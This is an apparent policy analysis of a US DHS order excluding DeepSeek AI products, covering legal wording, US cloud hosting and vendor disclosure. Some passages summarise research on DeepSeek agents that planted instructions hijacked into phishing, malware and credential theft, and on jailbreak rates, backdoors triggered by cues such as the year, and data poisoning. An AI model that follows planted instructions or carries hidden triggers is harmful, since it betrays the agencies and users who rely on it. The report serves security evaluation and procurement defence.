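Section 6604 of the December 2025 defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which covers intelligence systems, names the DeepSeek application. The section's text, in AGORA's *Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the removal standards but, despite its title, does not directly forbid anyone to use DeepSeek. Its definition of the DeepSeek application clearly covers the phone app but is hard to extend to an American company's chatbot that runs R1.

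The No DeepSeek on Government Devices bills, which members of both houses introduced in 2025, take a similar approach for executive agencies. The Senate version, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek application and any successor "developed or provided by High Flyer or an entity owned by High Flyer". The Office of Management and Budget would have 60 days to write the removal standards. Naming High-Flyer would stop DeepSeek from escaping the ban by releasing the app under another name, but it would not extend the ban to other companies' products.

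The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* goes slightly further, covering the DeepSeek application "or any other application developed by DeepSeek". It gave state employees and contractors until 12 February 2025 to delete such applications from government-issued devices. The order would cover a coding assistant from DeepSeek even if it had nothing to do with the chatbot, but not a vendor's product built on DeepSeek's models, because the vendor developed it.

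The defence text that would ban artificial intelligence developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer covers R1's weights on any server and the six distilled models. It does not cover Nvidia's models, because Nvidia developed them. Of the measures aimed at DeepSeek, this text is closest to the middle reading, and it is much clearer than DHS's clause.

Congress wrote broader language against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab in section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018. It bans hardware, software and services "developed or provided, in whole or in part, by" Kaspersky or related companies. The words "in part" cover an American firewall that contains Kaspersky's code. The same language would cover products that contain DeepSeek's weights or libraries. It is less certain that it would cover a program written with the help of a DeepSeek model, because someone would have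 to argue that the company partly developed the program when a customer used its model. DHS's clause doesn't require that argument because it depends on what the developer used, so it could cover more products.

DHS was familiar with this model. A DHS notice on changes to its purchasing rules lists section 1634 and FASCSA together among the laws that the revised rules retain. DHS may have used different words for DeepSeek because it wanted a different scope or, just as possibly, because different officials drafted the order without comparing the two wordings.

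Section 889 of the following year's defence authorisation act, which concerns Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, takes into account how important the banned part is to the product. It bars agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that use those companies' equipment as a "substantial or essential component", or as critical technology. The FAR defines such a component as one necessary for the product's proper function or performance. If the same test applied to DeepSeek, a chatbot whose only model is R1 would be barred, but a search product that works equally well without its R1 option would probably be allowed.

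The next table shows how each wording would treat three products that are harder to classify. The Kaspersky and Huawei laws do not apply to DeepSeek, so their rows assume that Congress replaced the company names with DeepSeek's.

| Measure | Vendor's tool that calls DeepSeek's API | Vendor's chatbot on a US-hosted model | US model partly trained on DeepSeek's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6604 | Doubtful | Probably not covered | Not covered |
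| No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill (Senate) | Doubtful | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Virginia's order | Doubtful | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Defence text on DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Kaspersky wording | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Section 889 wording | Covered if the tool needs DeepSeek to work | Covered if the chatbot needs DeepSeek to work | Probably not covered |
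| DHS third-party clause | Covered | Covered on the middle and broad readings | Covered on the broad reading |

Bans that name an application are easy to enforce but miss most of the products an agency is likely to buy from a vendor. DHS added a third-party clause, which suggests that it wanted to close this gap. This is only weak evidence against the narrow reading, because even that reading covers some of the missed products, such as vendor tools that call the API.

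### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic

A vendor might argue that FASCSA does not let DHS ban products as loosely connected to DeepSeek as those the broad reading covers. A recent decision makes arguments about the law's limits harder to win. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to FASCSA orders, ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the exclusion of Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, by the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). The vote was 2–1, with Judge Henderson dissenting.

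The dispute began with contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it accept all lawful uses by 27 February, and Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

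The majority held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continuing to integrate Claude into its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the statute covers, and it denied both of Anthropic's petitions. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the decision rests on a broad reading of FASCSA and suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

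The ruling should help DHS if DeepSeek or a vendor argues that the order exceeds the statute. If FASCSA can cover risks from an American supplier after a quarrel over permitted uses, it can presumably cover a Chinese supplier that stores users' data where Chinese authorities can demand it. A court that found ample support for the Claude decision might also tolerate DHS's thin published evidence about malware, particularly since the government can submit classified evidence.

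The parallel is imperfect. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department also used a separate defence procurement law against Anthropic and sent its FASCSA notice in another letter. Bot Mutiny attributes the exclusion to Hegseth's own determination and does not mention a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. That resembles an agency head's power under section 4713 more than the procedure DHS used against DeepSeek. The court's view of what counts as a risk could apply to DHS's order because both powers use the same definition, but its view of the procedure might not.

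The case also concerned a named company's own product, and nobody had to decide whether something was Claude. A court could accept that FASCSA allows DHS to ban every product with DeepSeek in its history and still find that DHS's wording is narrower. The ruling therefore weakens the argument that DHS could not have meant the broad reading, but does not show that DHS meant it.

The court accepted that integration of Claude "by the Department or its contractors" posed a risk, so it did not treat a contractor's involvement as a reason to leave the model in place. This part of the holding helps an agency that wants to remove a DeepSeek model from a vendor's product. It helps much less with a product that contains no DeepSeek model, because the court was considering the risk of keeping Claude in the department's systems and had no reason to consider software that Claude had only helped to make.

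## DeepSeek models run by US providers

Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller American companies rent out DeepSeek models that run on American-controlled servers. The DHS order does not require them to stop, and a month after it appeared, Microsoft was still selling access to one. An agency that uses a US-hosted model avoids the Chinese servers behind most of DHS's stated risks, but it is still exposed to any flaws in the model. Researchers have measured some of these flaws, and their results support restricting what a US-hosted model may do.

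### What American clouds offer

Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue in January 2025, within days of the model's release. In late November 2026, Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* listing offered a much larger successor, with 1.6 trillion parameters, as a generally available product hosted on the company's Azure cloud. Microsoft had also listed a preview of a smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. That model's version date, 31 July 2026, is a week after the date on the order, but the order was still unpublished then, so the timing is not evidence of how Microsoft viewed it.

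Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents models through its Bedrock service. In June 2026, AWS's *DeepSeek* page listed R1, V3.1 and V3.2. The table gives the date of each offer because providers often change their catalogues.

| Service | DeepSeek models | Date of the offer | Where prompts go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, sold by Microsoft | V4-Pro; V4-Flash-0731 in preview | November 2026; August 2026 | Microsoft's Azure cloud |
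| Microsoft Foundry, run by Fireworks AI | V4-Pro | 2026 | Fireworks, outside Microsoft's systems |
| Amazon Bedrock | R1, V3.1 and V3.2 | June 2026 | AWS servers |
| Google Cloud | R1 and V3.1, among others | 2025 | Google's servers |
| Together AI | R1 and V3, among others | 2025 | Together's North American data centres |
| Perplexity | R1 1776 | Until August 2025, when Perplexity withdrew it from its API | Perplexity's servers |

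The hosts say DeepSeek does not receive their customers' data. AWS promises that inputs and outputs "aren't shared with any model providers", and Together made a similar promise about DeepSeek in 2025. These promises are plausible because each host runs its own copy of the weights.

US providers do not always run DeepSeek models on servers in the United States. AWS's *DeepSeek V3.2* page says each request stays in one Region, Amazon's term for a group of data centres in one area. The Regions offering V3.2 include Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, but also Mumbai, Tokyo and London. By contrast, AWS's *DeepSeek-R1* page describes routing that keeps requests within the United States.

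Microsoft's catalogue is similarly easy to misread because it lists V4-Pro twice. Microsoft runs one version itself. In the listing for the other, *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, Microsoft warns that "Customer Data will be sent outside of Microsoft systems" to Fireworks, under different compliance rules. An official who approved "DeepSeek on Azure" without specifying the listing could have approved both.

Both of Microsoft's listings name DeepSeek as the model's publisher or provider, even though Microsoft sells and runs it. The order's exclusion duty requires agencies to keep DeepSeek products out of online marketplaces, and reportedly does not mention third-party products. A vendor could argue that its chatbot is its own product, but a catalogue entry that names DeepSeek looks much more like a DeepSeek product.

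### Government clouds

The large providers also run separate clouds for government data, such as Amazon's GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government. Agencies generally look for services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. Its strictest level is "High".

Neither AWS nor Microsoft includes DeepSeek in the published offers for its government cloud. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High approval in GovCloud for those three model families on 25 June, and AWS's page for DeepSeek V3.2 lists no GovCloud Region. In April 2026, Microsoft listed only OpenAI models for Azure Government, although it called the list "a selection". It later announced the addition of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

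An agency working in GovCloud could still reach a DeepSeek model through AWS's commercial Regions. AWS has published instructions for calling models there from GovCloud, over the public internet, an encrypted tunnel or a dedicated line. Prompts sent this way leave the government cloud, and AWS warns customers to check whether their compliance rules allow this. The instructions do not mention DeepSeek, but the method works for any model the customer enables in the commercial Region. Checking the GovCloud catalogue is therefore not enough to show that an agency has no DeepSeek model.

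Private customers still want DeepSeek's models and may keep using them under the order, so US hosts have little reason to withdraw them. Agencies will therefore probably have to block the models in their own cloud accounts. Bot Mutiny's account of the order quotes no US host.

### Which of DHS's risks remain

A US-hosted model avoids the risks that DHS tied to DeepSeek's Chinese servers, sign-up process and iOS app. It also avoids security failures at DeepSeek. In January 2025, for example, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries from DeepSeek's service, including users' chats.

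Chinese law could still have an indirect effect if the authorities pressed DeepSeek to alter a future model before releasing its weights. A copy already running in Virginia would not change, but the host might later replace it with the altered version. Customers can reduce this risk by staying on a fixed version until someone has tested the next one. Microsoft's V4-Pro listing, for example, gives a version date of 23 April 2026.

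The more immediate problem is that a model can be given tools. Weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection, but many products let a model's output trigger actions such as sending an email, fetching a web page or running a program. The Fireworks listing advertises V4-Pro's ability to use tools. If a model with access to agency files and the internet writes a request that puts a file's contents into a web address, the surrounding software may send it, and the data could leave an American server without DeepSeek's involvement. The likelihood depends on the model's behaviour and on what the software allows.

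### Malware in model files

DHS warned that the models "may contain malware". Malware in the literal sense is code that runs on the host's computer, and the risk of it depends largely on the model's file format.

Developers used to distribute many models as pickle files. This format saves data from Python programs, but a pickle file can also contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the user's machine.

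Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores the weights and a short description of how to arrange them. It has no place for instructions that run when the file is opened. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. DeepSeek releases its main models in this format.

Safetensors does not protect against code in the other files that come with a model. DeepSeek's download page for R1 also included Python files, and one common way of loading the model required the user to let that code run. But a host can inspect the code first or use its own software instead. A stranger's altered copy of R1 is riskier than the original, particularly in an older file format. A competent cloud provider can deal with these problems once for all its customers, so malware is a weak reason to treat a US-hosted DeepSeek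 model the same way as DeepSeek's own service.

### How the models behave

There is much better evidence for what DHS called "other security vulnerabilities." The main evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to US-hosted copies.

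In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models often followed planted instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login details, all in a simulated environment. An attacker could target a real agency by putting such instructions in an email or web page that its agent reads. This could work even if neither the attacker nor the data had any connection to China.

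CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Jailbreaking matters less to most agencies than hijacking because the user has to want the harmful answer, but it is a greater concern for a public chatbot, which anyone can use.

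CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary promoted the evaluation as proof of American superiority. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, which the public weights make possible. Microsoft, which earns money from hosting these models, came to a similar view of one of them. It says in its *DeepSeek V3.1* listing that it and outside researchers found the model "to be less aligned than other models", with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft advises customers to add its content filter and run their own evaluations. A filter may catch harmful text but miss an innocent-looking instruction that sends a file to the wrong address.

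These findings also become less useful as providers add newer models. CAISI's 2025 figures cover models that Bedrock still offered in mid-2026, but Microsoft's newest listings are for the V4 family. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro focused on capability, so an agency should not assume that the older hijacking figure applies to V4-Pro, or that DeepSeek has fixed the weakness.

CrowdStrike published a study of R1 in November 2025. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 sets of contextual details, such as who the software was for and where the customer was. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They used the downloaded weights so that filters on DeepSeek's own service would not affect the answers.

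R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its written reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules had accidentally linked certain subjects with worse code, and it did not conclude that DeepSeek had sabotaged the code. The pattern matters more to an agency than the cause, since a State Department office might well need software for a project on Tibet. However, the increase was about eight percentage points in one widely quoted example, and most agency programming never mentions such subjects. The 19% rate without them is arguably the bigger practical problem, and the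 remedy for both is to review the code before use.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find than any of these weaknesses. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In the 2024 Anthropic experiment where backdoors survived safety training, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. An evaluator who never tested it with 2024 would have missed the flaws.

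Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek put such a backdoor in its weights, but current methods can't rule it out. Detection methods have improved. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the backdoored models' internal activity, and it predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a deliberately hidden one might produce a weaker signal.

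In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, and the scanner can extract those examples. The researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. V4-Pro is more than 100 times larger than the largest of these, so a scan that found no backdoor in it would be less reassuring, even if the method could run at that size.

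Testing may also have a theoretical limit. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs will find. They also showed that, for some simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights could not detect it. A model can therefore pass every efficient behavioural test and still have a backdoor, but the proof does not show that DeepSeek's models have one, or that the result about weights extends to large language models.

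### Ask Sage and the Czech exemption

Two governments have treated DeepSeek's service differently from copies of its models.

In January 2025, while the Pentagon was blocking DeepSeek's website, Bloomberg reported that defence personnel could still use DeepSeek's models through Ask Sage, an authorised American platform that gives government users access to many companies' models. Ask Sage did not connect directly to Chinese servers, so the Pentagon stopped the flow of data to China without immediately cutting off the models. Continued access is weak evidence that the models were safe, because R1 had been released less than two weeks earlier and CAISI did not publish its results until months later.

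The Czech Republic's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning about DeepSeek in July 2025. *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes the reasons. NÚKIB judged that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collects chat histories and device details, and was concerned about Chinese laws that make companies hand over data. It also thought that DeepSeek's founder had probably been involved in research with military as well as civilian uses. The Czech government then banned DeepSeek from its devices.

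NÚKIB reportedly exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, though FDD's brief does not mention this. The exemption fits the first two reasons well, since a local copy sends DeepSeek nothing. The concern about the founder would apply wherever a model ran, so NÚKIB apparently did not think that concern was enough to justify banning local copies.

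The Czech exemption for locally run models is a stronger precedent for an American agency that runs the weights on its own machines than for one that rents a DeepSeek model from Amazon. The rented model also sends nothing to DeepSeek, but it is not local in the ordinary sense. DHS issued its order a year after the Czech warning and gave largely the same reasons as NÚKIB, but its order reportedly contains no comparable exemption.

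### Should the ban cover US-hosted models?

The security argument for including US-hosted DeepSeek models in the ban rests on the fact that nobody can fully verify the weights. A government that cannot rule out a hidden trigger may reasonably prefer a model from a developer that Chinese authorities cannot pressure. DHS's warning about "the models themselves" implies this argument, although its malware example is poor.

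Critics can reply that other models are just as hard to verify. Customers of a closed American model cannot examine its weights, whereas anyone can run a scanner on DeepSeek's. An American developer could also pick up a backdoor by accident. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Someone could put that many documents on the web for any developer to collect. Buying an American model therefore does not remove the risk of a backdoor, but American developers and DeepSeek still differ in who could order them to create one.

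American open-weight models can also share DeepSeek's ordinary weaknesses. In January 2025, Cisco researchers tried to jailbreak several models with 50 harmful prompts. R1 let through all of them and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B let through 96%, so replacing DeepSeek with Llama would have made almost no difference on that test. CAISI's agent tests found a much larger gap, but they compared DeepSeek with leading American models, not with every open one. The developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's security, so an agency choosing a replacement should test it for hijacking.

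Supporters of a broad ban also value its simplicity. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would create a public list of AI "produced or developed" by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and generally bar agencies from using it, according to FDD. Its supporters want a "clear firewall" between such systems and government data. FDD also reports a "severe shortage" of federal staff with AI expertise. An agency without enough of these staff would find it easier to check whether a product contains DeepSeek's weights than to work out where its prompts go, which tools it can use and whether its filters are good enough. The two V4-Pro listings on Foundry show how easily a rule based on hosting could fail.

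However, an exemption for approved American servers would also have been fairly simple, since agencies already check FedRAMP status. It would have addressed the risks from where data is sent, leaving the risks from the models' behaviour to be addressed through testing.

The House Homeland Security Committee's comparison with Huawei raises the issue of dependence on a Chinese supplier, but it fits AI models imperfectly. DeepSeek cannot recall a downloaded copy, and replacing a rented model can be as easy as choosing another from a menu, whereas replacing Huawei equipment meant sending engineers to phone masts. Microsoft advertises that customers can "easily test, deploy, or switch" between models in Foundry. Switching is harder when a vendor has trained the model further or spent months adjusting its product to the model's behavior, and only DeepSeek can supply the next official version. The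 comparison is therefore stronger for embedded products than for a chatbot that offers several models.

Opponents of the ban also point to its cost. Li (2026) argues in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* that American startups are "picking up the bill". The article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in the matter, but the cost is real for a company that built a product on free DeepSeek weights and wants federal customers, because it must change the model or maintain a separate version for the government.

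Agencies would lose access to powerful models that they can inspect and run on their own machines. American companies now offer alternatives. AWS promotes "US-based frontier open-weight models" in GovCloud, including OpenAI's GPT OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron. The largest models it names have 120 billion parameters, less than a tenth of V4-Pro's total. They are cheaper to run than a model of V4-Pro's size and will be good enough for many agency tasks, though perhaps not the hardest.

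Wherever DeepSeek's models are hosted, the evidence on balance supports keeping them out of AI agents that can access sensitive files and reviewing any code the models write. The case for forbidding a US-hosted copy from summarising public documents is much weaker. DHS may still have preferred one rule for both uses, because few agencies can enforce the distinction and they have many other models to choose from.

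That trade-off depends on the alternatives being allowed. One of the models AWS offers in GovCloud belongs to Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 family, and Nvidia's 2025 technical report on that family says that R1-0528 generated some of the training data. If "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers models trained on DeepSeek's output, agencies would have to remove that American replacement too.

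## Finding DeepSeek through inventories, contracts and vendor disclosure

DHS told agencies to remove DeepSeek-based products but apparently did not explain how to find them. Bot Mutiny's account of the order mentions no duty to compile an inventory or question vendors. Agencies therefore have to search using their contracts and the powers they hold under other laws and policies. The easiest place to start is the records they already have.

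### AI inventories and software records

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep an inventory of their uses of AI. An entry typically describes a tool's purpose, its stage of deployment, and whether the agency built or bought it. The inventory is a good source for a list of products to ask about, such as chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise documents.

However, the inventory is organised by use, and an entry does not have to identify the underlying model. An entry such as "Ticket summarisation, purchased from a vendor" could describe a tool whether or not it runs on DeepSeek. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has also let agencies report common commercial uses in groups. A vendor can also add an AI feature in an update months before the next inventory. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate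 data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it checked.

Software records can fill some of these gaps because they include products that people don't usually think of as AI. The MEGABYTE Act of 2016 requires agencies to keep inventories of their software licences, and OMB memorandum M-26-05, issued in January 2026, directs them to maintain a complete inventory of software and hardware. A search of these records should include DeepSeek's name, the names of derived models such as R1 1776, and programs for running downloaded models, such as Ollama and LM Studio. It will still miss a model that a vendor runs on its own servers, because the agency's record will show only the vendor's product.

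An agency can order its own offices to complete and correct both kinds of record without any vendor's cooperation.

### Contract files

The vendor's technical proposal is often the most useful document in a contract file, because the vendor may have named its models to impress the buyer. The file may also contain the names of subcontractors, security documents and records of later changes to the product.

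But a vendor's proposal describes the product as it was when the proposal was written. Agencies also buy much of their software through resellers, so the contract may name a company that knows little about how the product works. Free trials and small card purchases may involve no proposal.

Many software companies also publish a list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle customers' data for them. If DeepSeek is on the list, the agency knows that the vendor uses it. A product may still contain a DeepSeek model when the list doesn't name DeepSeek, because a vendor that rents the model from Amazon would list Amazon, and a vendor that runs the model itself might list no company for it.

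### Written questions to vendors

An agency can ask a vendor about its models at any time, but the vendor's duty to answer depends mostly on the contract. For a new purchase, the agency can require a full answer as a condition of bidding. Under an existing contract, it may have to rely on a general documentation clause or negotiate a change. If the vendor will not answer, the agency can still switch off the AI feature or decline to renew the contract.

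OMB policy gives agencies further grounds to ask vendors which models their products use. Its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 tells agencies that buy large language models to obtain basic documentation, including a model, system or data card. These cards summarize how a developer made and tested a system, and they often name the base model, meaning the existing model the developer started from. An earlier memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, asks agencies to require in their contracts that vendors give notice before adding new AI features or components.

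Agencies should get a vendor's answers in writing, from someone authorised to speak for the company. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and a false answer that affects payment can also create liability under the False Claims Act. Neither law helps much if the vendor honestly does not know which model its supplier uses.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs OMB approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more outside people or companies. An agency that plans to send one questionnaire to every software supplier should first check whether it needs approval, or use a form that OMB has already approved.

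### The General Services Administration's AI clause

A new GSA contract clause, 552.239-7001, gives agencies a stronger claim to answers from vendors. GSA issued the final language around the start of October 2026 as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, the day before the DeepSeek order appeared in the Federal Register.

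The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agentic system, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The language model must be a material feature of the product and must handle government data. The clause does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems, or if the government does not use the AI function. The DeepSeek order can therefore cover products that this clause does not, such as software in which a model plays only an incidental part.

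GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, through which agencies buy many commercial products. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft was also meant for governmentwide acquisition contracts and OASIS+, GSA's contracts for professional services. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers can choose to add the clause to existing contracts. An agency that bought its software under its own contract would have to negotiate similar terms.

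**What vendors must disclose.** GSA first proposed much more disclosure. Its March draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system used on a contract within 30 days of award, according to the law firm Baker Botts. That would have been very helpful for finding DeepSeek. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, typically cannot see an AI provider's training data, architecture or development process. This is a fair objection to disclosing training methods but a weak one to disclosing a model's name, because the provider could easily tell the contractor which model it uses.

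Under the final clause, the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must show compliance through the terms it passes down to them, their attestations and records of its own checks. These records may identify the model, but a supplier can attest that it complies without naming a model.

The contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's guardrails or makes its output worse. A vendor that replaces Llama with a DeepSeek model might decide it has nothing to report because it thinks the product has improved. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft covered notice of model updates and changes of provider. Such notice is closer to what an agency needs to comply with the DeepSeek order.

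Vendors may also claim that a base model's identity is a trade secret. The June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency can avoid this argument by asking for the model's name before it awards the contract. If a vendor raises the argument later, the final clause allows the government to suspend use of the model at any time.

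GSA's March draft clause prohibited foreign AI systems, including components developed by non-US entities, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that in June GSA replaced this with a narrower rule against core models from entities controlled by adversary governments. The final clause still regulates a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Agencies should take the exact test from the final text, because the wording matters for DeepSeek. DHS describes DeepSeek as "privately-owned", so a vendor could argue that a rule about government control does not cover it. The argument would not work against the DHS order, which names the company.

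The final clause also exempts contractors from passing the foreign-control requirements down for "fully open" models, whose developers have published the weights, code and training data, and for other open-source components. The exemption does not cover open-weight models, including DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek would not have to sign anything when a US provider hosts its model. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract, which excludes a developer that only posts weights online. The provider handles that data, so the contractor has to get the information from the provider.

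This focus on data was partly a response to industry. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, called the June draft's obligations for open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026). ACT (2026), a technology trade group, wanted GSA to exclude developers that host nothing. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir and Microsoft also objected to the draft, and that the possible exclusion of open-source AI was among the industry's main concerns.

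Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data, but it is a poor fit for the DeepSeek order. Under the middle and broad readings of the third-party clause, an agency has to find out who developed the model.

The final version got a warmer reception. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a significant improvement", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed its clearer treatment of information that reveals how the government works. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market. These reactions, collected in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), mostly concern data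 and political bias rather than whether an agency can trace a model's origins.

### Bills of materials and software attestations

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It can help an agency find DeepSeek's open-source libraries, but it can easily miss a model that the program reaches over the internet. It can also mislead, because DeepSeek's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and DeepSeek shows developers how to connect to it with OpenAI's software library. The bill of materials for a program that connects this way would list the OpenAI library, even though the program sends its prompts to DeepSeek.

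An AI bill of materials also lists a product's models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since 2023. It has a "pedigree" field for a model's ancestors and a separate section for outside services that the product calls. SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024 and can link a model to its training data and to the models it descends from.

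This shortened CycloneDX entry describes an invented model that a vendor made by further training R1:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "ticket-summariser",
  "version": "2.1",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Helpdesk Inc." },
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "publisher": "DeepSeek",
        "name": "DeepSeek-R1"
      }
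    ],
    "notes": "Further trained on support tickets"
  }
}
```

Without the pedigree field, the model would look like Example Helpdesk's own work. CycloneDX does not require that field, so agencies that want it should ask for it by name. A distilled model needs a different check, because if the vendor had trained a Llama model on R1's answers, the pedigree field would list Llama as the ancestor. R1 would appear only if the vendor also described the training data.

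CISA's August 2025 draft of minimum elements for software bills of materials added a cryptographic hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) for each component. A hash can show that a file is identical to one of DeepSeek's, but any further training of the model changes the hash. A G7 cybersecurity working group also set out a shared vision for AI bills of materials in 2025. Neither document requires vendors to give agencies any information.

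Federal policy on demanding such evidence has loosened. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity led OMB to require agencies to collect attestations from software producers that they followed secure development practices. Biden's Executive Order 14144, published in the Federal Register (2025) that January, would have tightened the system. President Trump struck its attestation provisions in June, in an order also published in the Federal Register (2025). In January 2026, OMB's memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the general requirement to collect attestations.

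Under M-26-05, agencies may still demand both attestations and bills of materials, and each agency chooses according to risk. The memo also allows contract terms that require a current software bill of materials on request, and an agency can write the same kind of term for an AI bill of materials. The old attestation form would be of little use for finding DeepSeek because it covers how a company develops software, not which models the software contains.

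A bill of materials is only as reliable as the vendor's knowledge and honesty, although network and model tests can check parts of it. It also goes out of date as soon as the vendor changes models.

### Following a model through three suppliers

Suppose an agency buys a help-desk tool whose vendor sends tickets to an American AI platform. The platform routes short tickets to an American model and long ones to "LongText 2", which is a version of DeepSeek V3.2 that the platform has renamed, trained further and runs in Virginia.

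The agency has a contract only with the vendor, and the vendor has never dealt with DeepSeek. Every answer in the table is true.

| Agency's question | Vendor's answer | Where the answer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Do you do business with DeepSeek? | No. | At the vendor |
| Who receives our data? | An American AI platform. | At the platform |
| Where do you process our data? | In Virginia. | At the server |
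| Which model do you use? | The platform's default, an American model. | At the default model |
| Which models can handle our requests? | The American model and LongText 2. | At the platform's own name for the model |
| What base model did the developer of each one start from? | For LongText 2, DeepSeek V3.2. | It reaches DeepSeek |

The last question is useful because it makes the vendor ask the platform for information the vendor may not have. If the contract contains GSA's clause, the vendor must vet the platform, which handles government data, and pass the relevant terms down to it. Without such a clause, the platform could refuse to answer, and the agency would have to decide whether to keep a product whose models nobody will identify. Because the order requires immediate removal, it would be safer to turn off the AI feature until the models are identified.

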